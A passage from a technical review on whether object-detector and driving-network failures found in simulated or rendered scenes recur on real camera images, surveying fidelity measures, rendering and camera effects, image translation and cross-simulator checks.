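A further test helps separate the effect of appearance from that of misplaced vehicles. When a generative model made the rendered images look more realistic, the detectors recovered 15% to 27% of the mAP they had lost. The vehicles were meant to stay in the same positions, so at least this much of the loss probably came from appearance. The rest could come from misplaced vehicles, differences in appearance that the model did not fix, or errors it introduced.

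These are also averages, and the study does not count how many vehicles the detectors missed in both versions.

### Neural reconstructions of recorded drives

A newer approach trains a neural network on the recorded images to learn the scene's appearance and shape, then renders the scene from the original viewpoint or a new one. Because it doesn't use a library of car models, each car keeps roughly its real shape, paint and reflections, and the copy should avoid failures caused by the wrong car model. It may introduce other failures, such as those caused by blur where the recording had too little information.

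Lindström and colleagues tested 3D detectors on reconstructions of this kind. Their detection agreement uses the detector's own results as ground truth, so it leaves out cars that the detector misses in both versions, which a recurrence rate has to count. Comparing both sets of detections with human labels for the recording would show which cars the detector found in both versions, only in the recording, only in the reconstruction, or in neither.

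Once a reconstructed scene is changed, the recording no longer contains a matching photograph. This also limits reconstructions as a source of test cases, because an engineer looking for failures usually wants to move the camera, add a pedestrian or bring another car closer. A high recurrence rate on unchanged scenes would make the edited scenes more credible, but wouldn't directly test them.

### Which differences matter for safety?

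A synthetic image can differ from a photograph in thousands of pixels without affecting any important decision. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines several kinds of fidelity to make this precise. Let *x*ₛ be a synthetic image made from a scene description, *x* a real image that fits the same description, and *f* the network under test.

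- **Input fidelity** requires the images themselves to be similar: *D*(*x*ₛ, *x*) ≤ ε, where *D* is a measure of distance and ε is the largest difference allowed.
- **Latent-feature fidelity** applies the same kind of limit to the activations inside the network.
- **Output fidelity** requires similar outputs: *D*(*f*(*x*ₛ), *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.
- **Safety-aware fidelity** requires the outputs to agree only about things that affect safety. A car just ahead counts, but a car too far away to matter does not.

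Cheng and colleagues show that similar images guarantee similar outputs only if the network is robust, meaning that changes smaller than the difference between the two images cannot alter its output much. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a photorealistic image can still produce a different result from the real image.

Each definition is satisfied if at least one real image fitting the description meets the requirement. This is a weak test when the description is broad. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a synthetic image, one similar miss among thousands of matching photographs would be enough, even if the detector found the pedestrian in all the others. The recurrence rate is a stricter test because it measures how often the failure happens.

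The experiment avoids this problem by pairing each synthetic image with one photograph. Cheng and colleagues selected 90 KITTI photographs and made three synthetic versions of each. A style-transfer tool made one version look like CARLA. A generative model redrew the scene for the other two, using its edges for one and a map of distances for the other. They ran three object detectors and counted the objects that a detector found in one image of a pair but missed in the other. They treated objects below a certain size in the image as too far away to matter.

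They also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness settings on the synthetic images. The table gives the number of disagreements under the best and worst of these.

| Detector | CARLA style | Redrawn from edges | Redrawn from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

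How the images were made usually mattered much more than the settings. The best settings also differed between detectors. Cheng and colleagues chose them using the same 90 images, so the improvement could be smaller on new images.

Each total combines false alarms and false confidence, cells *b* and *c* of the two-by-two table. The paper does not report how many objects a detector missed in both versions, so these totals cannot give a recurrence rate. Suppose 50 of FCOS's 105 disagreements were false alarms. Then 80% of its simulated failures would have recurred if it missed 200 objects in both versions, but only 9% if it missed 5.

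The CARLA-style images also kept the layout of the original photographs. A true CARLA scene would have different car models, backgrounds and lighting, and would probably produce more disagreements.

### The same output for a different reason

A detector may miss a pedestrian in both a photograph and its rendered copy for different reasons. The cause may be dark clothing against a dark wall in the photograph and an unnatural texture in the rendering. The failure recurs, but retraining the detector on the rendered scene may not fix the failure on the photograph. Some researchers therefore compare the parts of each image that determine the detector's output.

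Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, call their measure Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF). They tested it on three driving tasks: choosing a steering angle, marking the area where a car can drive and marking lane lines. None of the systems was an object detector. A later and more detailed study, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, computes the evidence map for an image *x* as follows:

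1. It reduces the network's output to one number, *s*(*x*), such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to a lane line.
2. It sets a target 0.1 away from that number.
3. It gradually changes the pixels so that the output moves towards the target, while keeping the changes small and smooth.
4. Among the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the intended change in output, it selects the one that differs least from the original.
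5. It records how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels.

In step 3, the altered image *x*′ is the one that minimises:

*J*(*x*′) = (*s*(*x*′) − *s*ₜₐᵣ𝓰ₑₜ)² + *w* · mean|*x*′ − *x*| + λ · TV(*x*′)

The first term measures the distance from the target output, the second the average change to the pixels, and the third the roughness of the image. *w* and λ weight the last two terms. The pixels that change most have the greatest influence on the output, and they form the evidence map *M*.

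To compare a real image with its synthetic copy, the method shrinks both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and averages the squared differences:

DFF = (1/256) Σ (*M*ᵣₑₐₗ − *M*ₛᵧₙₜₕₑₜᵢ꜀)²

Despite its name, a lower DFF means better agreement. If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a strong negative correlation across images.

In their first study, Safaei and colleagues used 2,126 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 and measured the correlation on held-out pairs. In the later study, they used 96 KITTI photographs from three scenes, but the synthetic images came from ten generative models trained to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, not directly from the game engine. They then repeated the test on 60 pairs from two other scenes.

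| Task | First study | Later study, 96 pairs | Later study, 60 pairs from other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | +0.13 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

All the correlations were weak, and for two of the three tasks the correlation changed sign between the studies. Similar outputs were therefore a poor indication of whether the network had used similar evidence.

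The later study also checked that DFF can detect a real change in evidence. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch added to the corner of the image and another to rely on the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. DFF relative to the original was about twice as high for the patch-reliant copy as for the road-reliant copy. The patch-reliant copy's evidence map was also concentrated on the patch.

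There is still reason to be cautious about the near-zero correlations, because output agreement was low overall. The regions marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of only 0.45, and the average score for lane lines was 0.12 out of 1. The experiment therefore contains relatively few cases in which the outputs nearly match, and those cases matter most.

The evidence maps may also be unreliable. When the researchers measured evidence with a second method, the two methods ranked the pairs similarly for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but not for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Unreliable measurements tend to weaken correlations even when the true relationship is strong. The drivable-area result is the most convincing because the two methods agreed and the correlation under study was still weak.

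*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adds up the evidence for each type of object in the scene to try to make the maps more useful. For the drivable-area task, cars, poles and walls had more influence on the output in Virtual KITTI 2 than in the photographs, while buildings, fences and trucks had less. In principle, engineers could use this to decide which parts of a simulator to improve. But in the later study with generated images, poles had less influence than in the photographs, so the findings may depend on the images or the method. The steering maps in *C-DFF* are especially doubtful because, in a check of 50 runs, the typical altered image missed its target output by 0.40, five times the study's tolerance of 0.08.

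The method could work for object detectors with a different choice of *s*. For a missed car, *s* could be the highest confidence of any box that overlaps the car enough, and the target could be the detection threshold. The evidence map would then show which pixels would have to change for the detector to find the car. Researchers could apply the method to the vehicles that YOLOv8 misses in both KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, after matching those vehicles and correcting the labels.

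## How texture, lighting, camera and scene content change detector errors

A rendered street differs from a photograph in many ways. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* lists differences in object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor, background and scene composition. Few researchers have tested how much each difference matters by changing it alone, keeping the same detector and counting the objects the detector starts or stops missing. Most experiments on the causes of the gap between rendered and real images train detectors on rendered images and then measure their accuracy on photographs. They show how the differences affect training, not how they change the errors of a given detector.

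### Training on game images is a different experiment

In *Driving in the Matrix* (2016), Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on GTA V images and tested it on 7,481 KITTI photographs. For comparison, they trained the same network on 2,975 Cityscapes photographs. A detection needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as correct, and the table gives mAP for cars at KITTI's three levels of difficulty.

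| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from GTA V | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 from GTA V | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 from GTA V | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2,975 from Cityscapes | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The network trained on 50,000 game images beat the one trained on photographs, but it needed 17 times as many images. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues attribute the need for more images to the game's narrower range of lighting, colour and texture. The comparison may also favour the game images, because the team derived the Cityscapes boxes from rough outlines of the cars, and small errors in a box matter at a threshold of 0.7.

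The order reverses when the training sets are the same size. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, trained Faster R-CNN on 2,975 images from either GTA V or Cityscapes and tested it on KITTI with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Average precision was 46.8 with GTA V and 62.7 with Cityscapes.

Results for CARLA are similar. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) tested the detector YOLO26m on 500 photographs from real roadside cameras. The boxes that matched real objects had an average IoU of 0.80 when the detector was trained on COCO photographs, but only 0.54 when it was trained on 4,748 CARLA images. Training the CARLA version further on 500 real roadside images raised its average to 0.89. The study didn't test a version trained on the roadside images without the CARLA images, so we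 can't tell whether the CARLA images contributed anything.

*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated event camera did poorly on real recordings, and that even small amounts of real training data helped considerably. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures.

None of these experiments shows whether failures found in simulation recur on real images. The training experiments compare detectors trained on rendered images with detectors trained on photographs, testing both on photographs. An engineer who searches CARLA for failures usually has a detector trained on photographs and needs to know how often its failures on rendered images recur on photographs. Measuring that requires running the detector on rendered images, which the training experiments never do. Even then, its accuracy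 on rendered images would show only how many objects it misses, not whether it misses the same objects in photographs.

A game can be good for training detectors but poor for finding failures that recur on real images, or the reverse. If a game draws windscreens in an odd way, a detector trained on it learns to accept them and may still find nearly every car in photographs. A detector trained on photographs may miss the game's cars because of their windscreens, and those misses would not recur on real images. If the game instead draws cars accurately but has only ten models, a detector trained on it may fail on real vans, which it has never seen. Yet a detector trained on photographs could respond to the ten models as it does to real cars, so its failures on them would recur on real images.

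This distinction mattered in the earlier comparison of lunar rocks, where the detector trained on photographs responded more consistently to real and synthetic images than the detectors trained on renderings did.

### Texture, paint and colour

Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, trained a network to make GTA V frames look like Cityscapes photographs. The network adds gloss to cars, smooths the asphalt and covers dry hills with greenery, which gives some idea of how the game's images differ from the photographs. The greenery reflects the German climate rather than a fault in the rendering, so part of the domain gap is a difference between places.

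Richter and colleagues measured the remaining difference by comparing patches with similar content, using internal features of the image-recognition network VGG-16. An older method that changes only pixel colours, not textures or shapes, reduced the difference by 57% at one layer of the network and by 77% at a deeper one. Their own method reduced it by 98% at both. Colour therefore explains much of the difference measured with VGG-16, but Richter and colleagues did not test whether an object detector would make fewer errors.

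A direct test would repaint or retexture a car, keep its shape and position, and run the same detector on both versions. The image generator SCROD, built by Boreiko and colleagues, comes close to this. It works in five steps:

1. It cuts a car out of a real photograph.
2. It extracts the car's edges and generates a new car with the same edges in a chosen colour.
3. It rotates the car to a chosen angle.
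4. It sets the car's size and position.
5. It leaves the background plain or has a generative model paint one.

In one scene, the RetinaNet detector's errors depended on the car's colour. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* extends the method to several cars. In one of its scenes, Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat. Changing the sports car's colour restored the correct label with high confidence.

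If such failures exist on real roads, a photograph of the same car in another colour would not reveal them. Small differences in geometry matter too. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupe as a suitcase in all 16 versions of a scene, but as a car in all 16 when the coupe was turned by 10 degrees. The scenario programs that Kim and colleagues used to search nuScenes allowed more variation than that, so a photograph could match the program and still not show the failure.

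Neither study photographed real cars in the failing colours and poses, so the generated images may have caused some of the failures. The later study generated 1,200 two-car scenes, with nine images of each, and scored how far each detector fell short of full confidence that the target was a car. YOLOv5x6 had the best published accuracy on COCO photographs, but on these scenes it scored 31.5, compared with 11.2 for Faster R-CNN and 17.6 for RT-DETR, where lower is better. The study interprets this as a sign that average scores hide weak spots. However, YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, and the example scenes in the paper are 512 pixels wide or smaller, so image size could also explain the result.

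The closest equivalent test for CARLA is by Cheng and colleagues, who gave KITTI photographs a CARLA-like style. Style transfer changes colour, texture and apparent lighting together, so this test cannot isolate the effect of texture.

### Shadows, exposure and darkness

Designers of game engines aim for speed and for images that look good to people. In *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, Hagn and Grau (2022) object that users cannot see how these engines compute lighting, and that the engines usually output only 8 bits per colour channel (256 levels of brightness).

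This limits what a tester can do with exposure, the amount of light a camera collects. Carlson and colleagues model the brightness *I* of a pixel as:

*I* = 255 / (1 + e^(−*AS*))

Here *S* is the incoming light and *A* sets the contrast. They overexpose an image by calculating *S* for each pixel, adding a constant and converting the result back to brightness. If *A* and the constant are both 1, a white car with a brightness of 200 against a sky of 250 becomes 232 against 253, so the difference between them falls by more than half. A detector may then lose the car's outline.

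The calculation fails for a pixel already at 255, because no finite value of *S* gives that brightness. If the game renders both the sky and a sunlit bonnet as pure white, a tester can't recover the difference between them by darkening the image. Hagn and Grau avoid this problem by rendering images in Blender with a much wider range of brightness, then applying exposure afterwards.

Direct evidence on lighting is scarce. At the rebuilt intersection in Eindhoven, darkness hurt a YOLOv8 detector far more in simulation than in the real images. That comparison doesn't show whether headlights, reflections, street lighting or missing camera noise caused the difference.

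Researchers could run a better test with a fixed roadside camera. Parked cars stay in place as the light changes, so they could be photographed from noon to midnight and rendered under the same lighting. If the detector missed the same cars at the same times in both sets, that would show that its lighting failures recur on real images. Researchers could then turn off shadows or reflections in the renderer one at a time to see which caused any mismatch.

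### Lens, sensor and image processing

A real camera degrades the scene before a detector sees it. Carlson and colleagues imitate five of these effects, in the order in which a camera produces them:

- **Chromatic aberration** leaves coloured fringes along edges, because the lens bends each colour differently.
- **Blur** comes from imperfect focus.
- **Exposure** can make bright or dark areas lose detail.
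- **Noise** adds random variation to each pixel, some of which depends on its brightness.
- **Colour shift** comes from the camera's own processing, such as its white balance.

They added each effect separately to a training set of 2,975 images, trained Faster R-CNN on the original and altered images together, and tested it on 1,480 KITTI photographs. They repeated this with two sets of real training images. The table shows the change in average precision for cars, in points.

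| Effect added to training images | Virtual KITTI | GTA V | KITTI (real) | Cityscapes (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | +6.5 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Blur | +5.1 | +2.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Exposure | +2.8 | +1.1 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Noise | +4.0 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Colour shift | +4.0 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| All five | +7.3 | +4.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| *Average precision without effects* | *54.6* | *46.8* | *79.1* | *62.7* |

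The effects helped most with rendered training images, which fits the idea that game engines leave out something important about cameras. But the gain from each effect can't be treated as a separate share of the gap, because the network learns much of the same thing from different effects. For Virtual KITTI, the five individual gains add up to 22.4 points, while all five effects together gave only 7.3.

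Part of the gain may be unrelated to rendering. The effects also improved the network trained on KITTI, even though its training and test photographs came from the same dataset. Adding altered copies also doubled the number of images the network processed in the same number of passes. But extra images alone are unlikely to explain the result, because random rotations, scaling and cropping lowered average precision by 3.1 points in a separate test on the full Virtual KITTI set.

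A network trained on Cityscapes photographs scored 16 points lower on KITTI than one trained on KITTI itself. The shortfall for Virtual KITTI was 25 points, so the gap between two real datasets was about two-thirds as large. Carlson and colleagues point out that the Cityscapes and KITTI photographs differ visibly in colour, blur and exposure, although they were taken in similar cities and weather. A tester who compares CARLA images with photographs from a different camera may therefore blame the renderer for a difference that two real cameras would also show.

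Later researchers fitted the effects to a particular camera instead of choosing them at random. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) learns the effects from a real dataset and applies them to synthetic training images. Hagn and Grau measured noise in about ten Cityscapes photographs and colour fringes in another ten, then adjusted the settings automatically. They tested a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class, rather than an object detector. Adding the fitted effects to its synthetic training images raised its average IoU on Cityscapes from 40.4% to 47.6%, a larger gain than random settings gave.

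Hagn and Grau's experiment measures the effect of training data, although they present their method as useful for testing too. They run two networks, one trained on synthetic images and one on Cityscapes, on the same real photographs and compare the scores using the Wasserstein distance. No network is tested on both the rendered and the real version of a scene. Their measure can also change when the training and test datasets are swapped, which is another reason not to infer how a photograph-trained detector will behave on renderings from how a rendering-trained detector behaves on photographs.

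Camera models have since become more common in rendering tools. The synthetic driving dataset *VALERIE22* (2023) includes noise, blur, colour fringes and exposure control tuned to resemble Cityscapes. Unreal Engine, which CARLA runs on, has no realistic noise model, so *TaCOS* (2024) adds noise calibrated on a physical camera to the engine's images.

Testing a detector on images rendered without camera effects could hide real failures or create artificial ones. A distant pedestrian may be clear in a clean rendering but obscured by noise in a real camera image, so the test may overstate the detector's reliability. The unnatural sharpness may also confuse a detector trained on photographs, causing failures that would not occur on real images. A tester could measure both effects by adding a calibrated camera model to rendered copies of real photographs, then checking which changes in the detector's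 misses bring its results closer to those on the originals.

### Objects missing from the simulated world

More realistic images do not always make better training data, because the contents and layout of a scene can matter more. In the table above, training on Virtual KITTI gave a score 7.8 points higher than training on GTA V, although GTA V looks more realistic. Carlson and colleagues think this is mostly because Virtual KITTI shares KITTI's layout and image features.

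GTA V and Cityscapes differ in layout too. Richter and colleagues found that the top of the image is more likely to show sky in GTA V and trees in Cityscapes. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found cars spread over a much wider area of the image in GTA V than in Cityscapes.

Searching a simulated world cannot reveal errors caused by objects missing from that world. If it has no bins, for example, the search cannot show that the detector mistakes bins for pedestrians. Such errors appear only on real images, so they add to false confidence and lower the share of real failures that simulation finds.

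Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, measured an error of this kind, though with LiDAR rather than a camera. They trained detectors on digital twins of real intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles, which others had built in CARLA. Neither twin had walking pedestrians, so they generated some and added them to the training data. On labelled real validation frames from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian boxes fell on clutter that the twin lacked, such as bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs and parked bikes.

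Chen and Kuo then added eight kinds of street clutter to the training scenes, without labels, so that the detector could learn to ignore them. Their result doesn't show that a camera detector would make the same mistakes, because a bin and a person can look alike in a sparse set of laser points but very different in a colour image. The photographs used to train a camera detector would probably also include many bins. But the twin lacked bins whichever sensor was simulated, so a camera test in it could not reveal errors involving bins either.

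The twin's objects can also be the wrong size. The median truck in the Los Angeles twin was 5.2 metres long, compared with 7.8 metres in the real labels. Some of the difference may come from how annotators draw boxes, but a camera test with trucks this short would be weak evidence of how a detector handles a long truck that fills most of the image.

Before searching for failures, engineers can run the detector on unlabelled real images from the intended location, inspect its most confident boxes and list any objects that are missing from the simulator.

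### Making rendered test images look real

A tester can pass each rendered image through a generative model that makes it look like a photograph, rather than correcting textures, lighting and camera effects one by one. The detector then runs only on the translated image, and the engine's labels still provide the ground truth. Researchers have proposed translation for testing driving systems as well as for training them, for example in *Bridging the gap between real-world and synthetic images for testing autonomous driving systems* (Amini and Nejati, 2024). *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses diffusion models, a common type of image generator, to extend the conditions that driving tests cover.

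An automated search for detector failures may need thousands of images, so the speed of making them realistic matters. *REGEN* (2025) uses a slow image translator to make realistic versions of GTA V frames, then trains a smaller network on the pairs of original and translated frames to do the same translation in real time.

#### What the steering experiments measured

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) tested translation with two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, that steer a model car from camera images. It replicated a 2020 study by Haq and colleagues, which paired real and simulated drives if a network steered similarly in both. That method could pair very different images. In one pair, a shadow hid the right-hand lane line in the simulated image but not in the photograph.

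Stocco and colleagues recorded 7,906 images over 31 real drives and used CycleGAN, an image translator, to redraw each one in the simulator's style with the same road layout. They then ran the networks on both versions and compared the steering errors.

For the networks trained on real images, the average error differed by 0.06 for Autumn and 0.02 for Chauffeur, where 0.1 corresponds to 2.5 degrees of steering. The errors showed no statistically significant difference in 17 of the 31 drives for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur. When the researchers repeated the older matching method, these counts were 1 and 7.

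A non-significant result does not prove that the errors were the same. For Chauffeur, all 24 of those comparisons had too little statistical power to detect a difference reliably. Every difference was negligible or small for both networks, which is more reassuring.

In the experiment, this change of style had little effect on steering. The result provides less evidence about translated simulator images, because the experiment translated real images into simulated ones, while testing usually translates simulated images into realistic ones. A simulator's own images also differ from photographs in geometry and content, and in the later obstacle experiment, fully simulated images did make a steering network fail. Steering results also provide little evidence about whether a detector would find a small pedestrian, who may cover only a few dozen pixels.

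The clearest evidence for object detectors comes from Lim and colleagues, who recovered part of the lost accuracy by translating their rendered images. Their result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the remaining failures were more likely to recur on real camera images.

#### Removed and invented objects

The main objection to translation is that it may change the scene's contents. Hagn and Grau warn that if the goal is to check that a detector finds every pedestrian, a translator that adds objects makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

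Richter and colleagues reported that several earlier translators put trees in the sky of GTA V images and a star logo at the bottom. This happens because Cityscapes photographs often have trees at the top and show the camera car's bonnet, with its star, at the bottom. The translators learn to produce images that a second network, trained to separate real images from translated ones, misclassifies as real. If trees help the second network identify real images, the translator learns to add trees.

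To fix this, they gave the second network much smaller patches, about 7% of the image instead of 30% to 50%, and compared real and game patches with similar content. They also penalised large changes to the image's structure. In 50,000 comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the results more realistic than those of other methods. But people comparing images for realism may not notice when a small object, such as a distant cyclist, has disappeared.

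Even a small change by the translator can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. If the translator erases a pedestrian, the engine's label remains, and a correct detector appears to have missed someone. If it draws a half-hidden car more clearly, it may hide a real failure. The risk is probably greatest for unusual scenes, because the translator is trained on ordinary street photographs and may make them look more typical.

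*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* tests its generated backgrounds on 120 scenes with nine images each. After a model painted the background, the researchers outlined each car again and measured how well the new outline matched the original. They also compared the pixels inside the car before and after painting, and had a second model answer questions about the road and the cars. One background model tended to enlarge the cars, and another kept the road in place but altered the cars' colours. A combination of the two did best overall.

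These checks cover the cars the researchers placed but do not count extra objects in the background. The study also takes the median result across the nine images of each scene, so one badly drawn image has little influence. But a mistake the generator makes in most of the nine would still count as a detector failure.

*A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) edits game images with a diffusion model, chosen partly because it keeps the original layout, then uses a second model to match the style of a real dataset. Keeping the layout helps the engine's labels stay correct, but a tester would still need to check small and partly hidden objects one by one.

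#### Why realism scores are not enough

Researchers often judge translated images with a realism score, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) is about such scores in driving tests. Richter and colleagues point out that a translator could score very well on one common measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, by ignoring the game image and returning any real photograph.

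Chen and Kuo made synthetic LiDAR frames that scored 0.947 for realism on the Hannover site, almost the same as the 0.949 between two sets of real frames. But only about 29% of the points came from the digital twin. The rest were random points, added to give each small region of space the right density. The frames were built to score well on realism, but the score ignores individual objects, so there is little reason to expect a detector to respond to these frames as it does to real ones.

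After Hagn and Grau fitted the camera effects, their performance-based measure improved on every dataset they compared, but the Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular realism score, improved on only four of seven.

A better test of translation would run one detector on a real photograph, a rendered copy of it, such as those in Virtual KITTI 2, and the translated rendering. In the earlier example of renderings that are harder than reality, the detector missed 300 objects in the renderings, including all 100 that it missed in the photographs, so the recurrence rate was 33%. If translation reduces the simulated misses to 150, of which 90 recur, the recurrence rate rises to 60%, but 10 of the real failures no longer appear in the simulated images. An engineer might accept that loss when each false alarm takes a lot of work to investigate, but not if all 10 are missed pedestrians.

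## Failures that come from the renderer alone

A detector failure caused by the renderer alone would not occur in a real photograph of the same scene, but an engineer who searches CARLA for failures seldom has that photograph. The nearest substitute is to keep the scene fixed and change only how the engine renders it. If the detector then finds a car it had missed, the miss depended on the rendering. This suggests, but does not prove, that the detector would also find the car in a real photograph, because the second rendering could be the misleading one.

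The tester has to separate the effects of the renderer from those of the scene. A car's colour and the sun's position are part of the scene, and a detector may also miss black cars in low sun on real camera images. The formula for how paint reflects light, the texture resolution and the number of samples per pixel are part of the renderer. If a miss vanishes when the tester paints a black car white, the detector may have a real weakness with black cars.

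### A wrong image, a wrong label or an impossible scene

A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels. If the engine samples the scene once per pixel, a thin arm or leg can fall between samples, so the outline breaks up and flickers as the camera moves. This is aliasing, and anti-aliasing reduces it by taking more samples or blending them. Engines also reduce computation by replacing distant objects with simpler models, so a car can change shape or appear suddenly as the camera approaches.

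Two papers report faults in CARLA's images. *Descriptor* (2025), which presents a set of questions about traffic images, says that reviewers checked all its CARLA images by hand and removed some because of faulty textures, extreme lighting or shadow bugs. *CARLA2Real* (2024) reports that the older CARLA towns use crude 3D models with little information about materials. CARLA's channel for precomputed shadows was also completely black, although an engine can still compute shadows while it runs.

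A simulator can attach a wrong label to a correct image. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) found that CARLA's automatic boxes include objects hidden behind buildings. A detector that correctly reports nothing there is counted as missing an object. Testers can prevent this by having the engine record which object each pixel shows, then dropping labels for objects with too few visible pixels.

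CARLA's ground-truth boxes can also extend past the edge of the image, which gives negative coordinates. Suppose a car's box is 250 pixels wide, but only 100 pixels lie inside the image. A detector that boxes the visible part perfectly gets an IoU of 0.4 and fails at a threshold of 0.5. Cutting the ground-truth box off at the image edge fixes this.

Other failures come from scenes that could not occur, such as two cars that intersect or a pedestrian inside a wall. The reviewers in *Descriptor* also found objects in the wrong place. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call a failure spurious if the test breaks an assumption about the conditions in which the system will operate. One of their examples is an aircraft autopilot that must reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. The autopilot fails if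 the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle low, which the aircraft's handbook rules out for a climb.

The software learns rules that predict which tests will fail, with an average accuracy of 83%. A person still has to judge each rule, so that figure does not measure how well the software recognises spurious failures. None of the main examples uses a camera, but the method could suit detectors. For example, if the software learned that a detector fails whenever more than 95% of a car is hidden, engineers could decide whether the requirement should cover such cars.

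Redrawing a scene in a second engine mainly exposes faulty images. It does not reveal that a scene is physically impossible, because the scene is the same in both engines. It can also miss labeling errors. For example, if both engines label every object in front of the camera, both will label a car that is hidden from view.

### Drawing the same scene again

The cheapest check stays within one engine:

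1. Save the scene, including the camera, weather and car colours. Render it several times to see how much the detector's confidence varies by itself.
2. Change one drawing setting at a time, such as the anti-aliasing, the texture detail or the lighting model.
3. Compare each change in confidence with the variation from step 1.

If stronger anti-aliasing alone raises the detector's confidence from 0.3 to 0.7, coarse sampling probably caused the miss. If no change in render settings raises it, the tester has ruled out only the settings tried. The game imagery could still be at fault, since a 3D car model with the wrong shape looks wrong at every setting.

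Rendering the scene in a second engine changes many things at once, usually including the 3D models. If the detector still misses the object, the original renderer is less likely to be the cause, but if the miss disappears, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. PeVi gets the positions of nearby objects from a sensor component, then uses a camera to decide whether an object is a pedestrian. The scene was a straight road with one person crossing. A guided search found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, and the researchers replayed each set in the other simulator.

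PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios. Only 78 of these (34%) were also dangerous misses in Pro-SiVIC. In 106, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Among the 123 that stayed dangerous, 63% of the misses recurred. That is 1.5 times PeVi's overall Pro-SiVIC miss rate of 42% in the 275 scenarios that were dangerous in both simulators (a lift of 1.5). Going from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, 212 of 236 misses (90%) recurred, and the other 24 scenarios were no longer dangerous.

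Speed explains some of this agreement, since PeVi failed in every scenario from either search where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. The disagreements are also hard to interpret, because PreScan's pedestrian was a man and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes, and the simulated sensors differed too. The 45 misses that vanished depended on the simulator, but not necessarily on how it rendered the scene.

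### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used agreement between two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict where a lane-keeping network would leave the road in a third simulator, a digital copy of the Donkey Car. They call the first two "digital siblings".

The researchers grouped roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they measured the share of drives that failed in each sibling and multiplied the two shares to get a score. If a network fails in 80% of drives in one sibling and 50% in the other, the group scores 40%. If it never fails in one of them, the group scores zero.

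The table shows how well the scores correlated with the failure rates in the third simulator. Each of the three networks had one version that used simulator images and another that used images translated to look real.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulator | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulator | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
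| Epoch | Simulator | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Translated | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combined score did best in four of the six cases, twice by 0.01 or less. It also did best in four of six on a separate measure of how well the scores identified groups of roads with failures. Even a small gain is useful if the tester doesn't know which simulator is better. In one group of roads, Dave-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, and the combined score correctly predicted no failures. In another group, Dave-2 failed every time in both Udacity and BeamNG but only half the time in the third simulator.

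The reference was a simulation, so these results do not show that the siblings predict failures of a physical car. The networks had also trained on images from all three simulators, while every engine's images differ from the training data of a detector trained on photographs. Lane-keeping failures depend on simulated physics as well as images.

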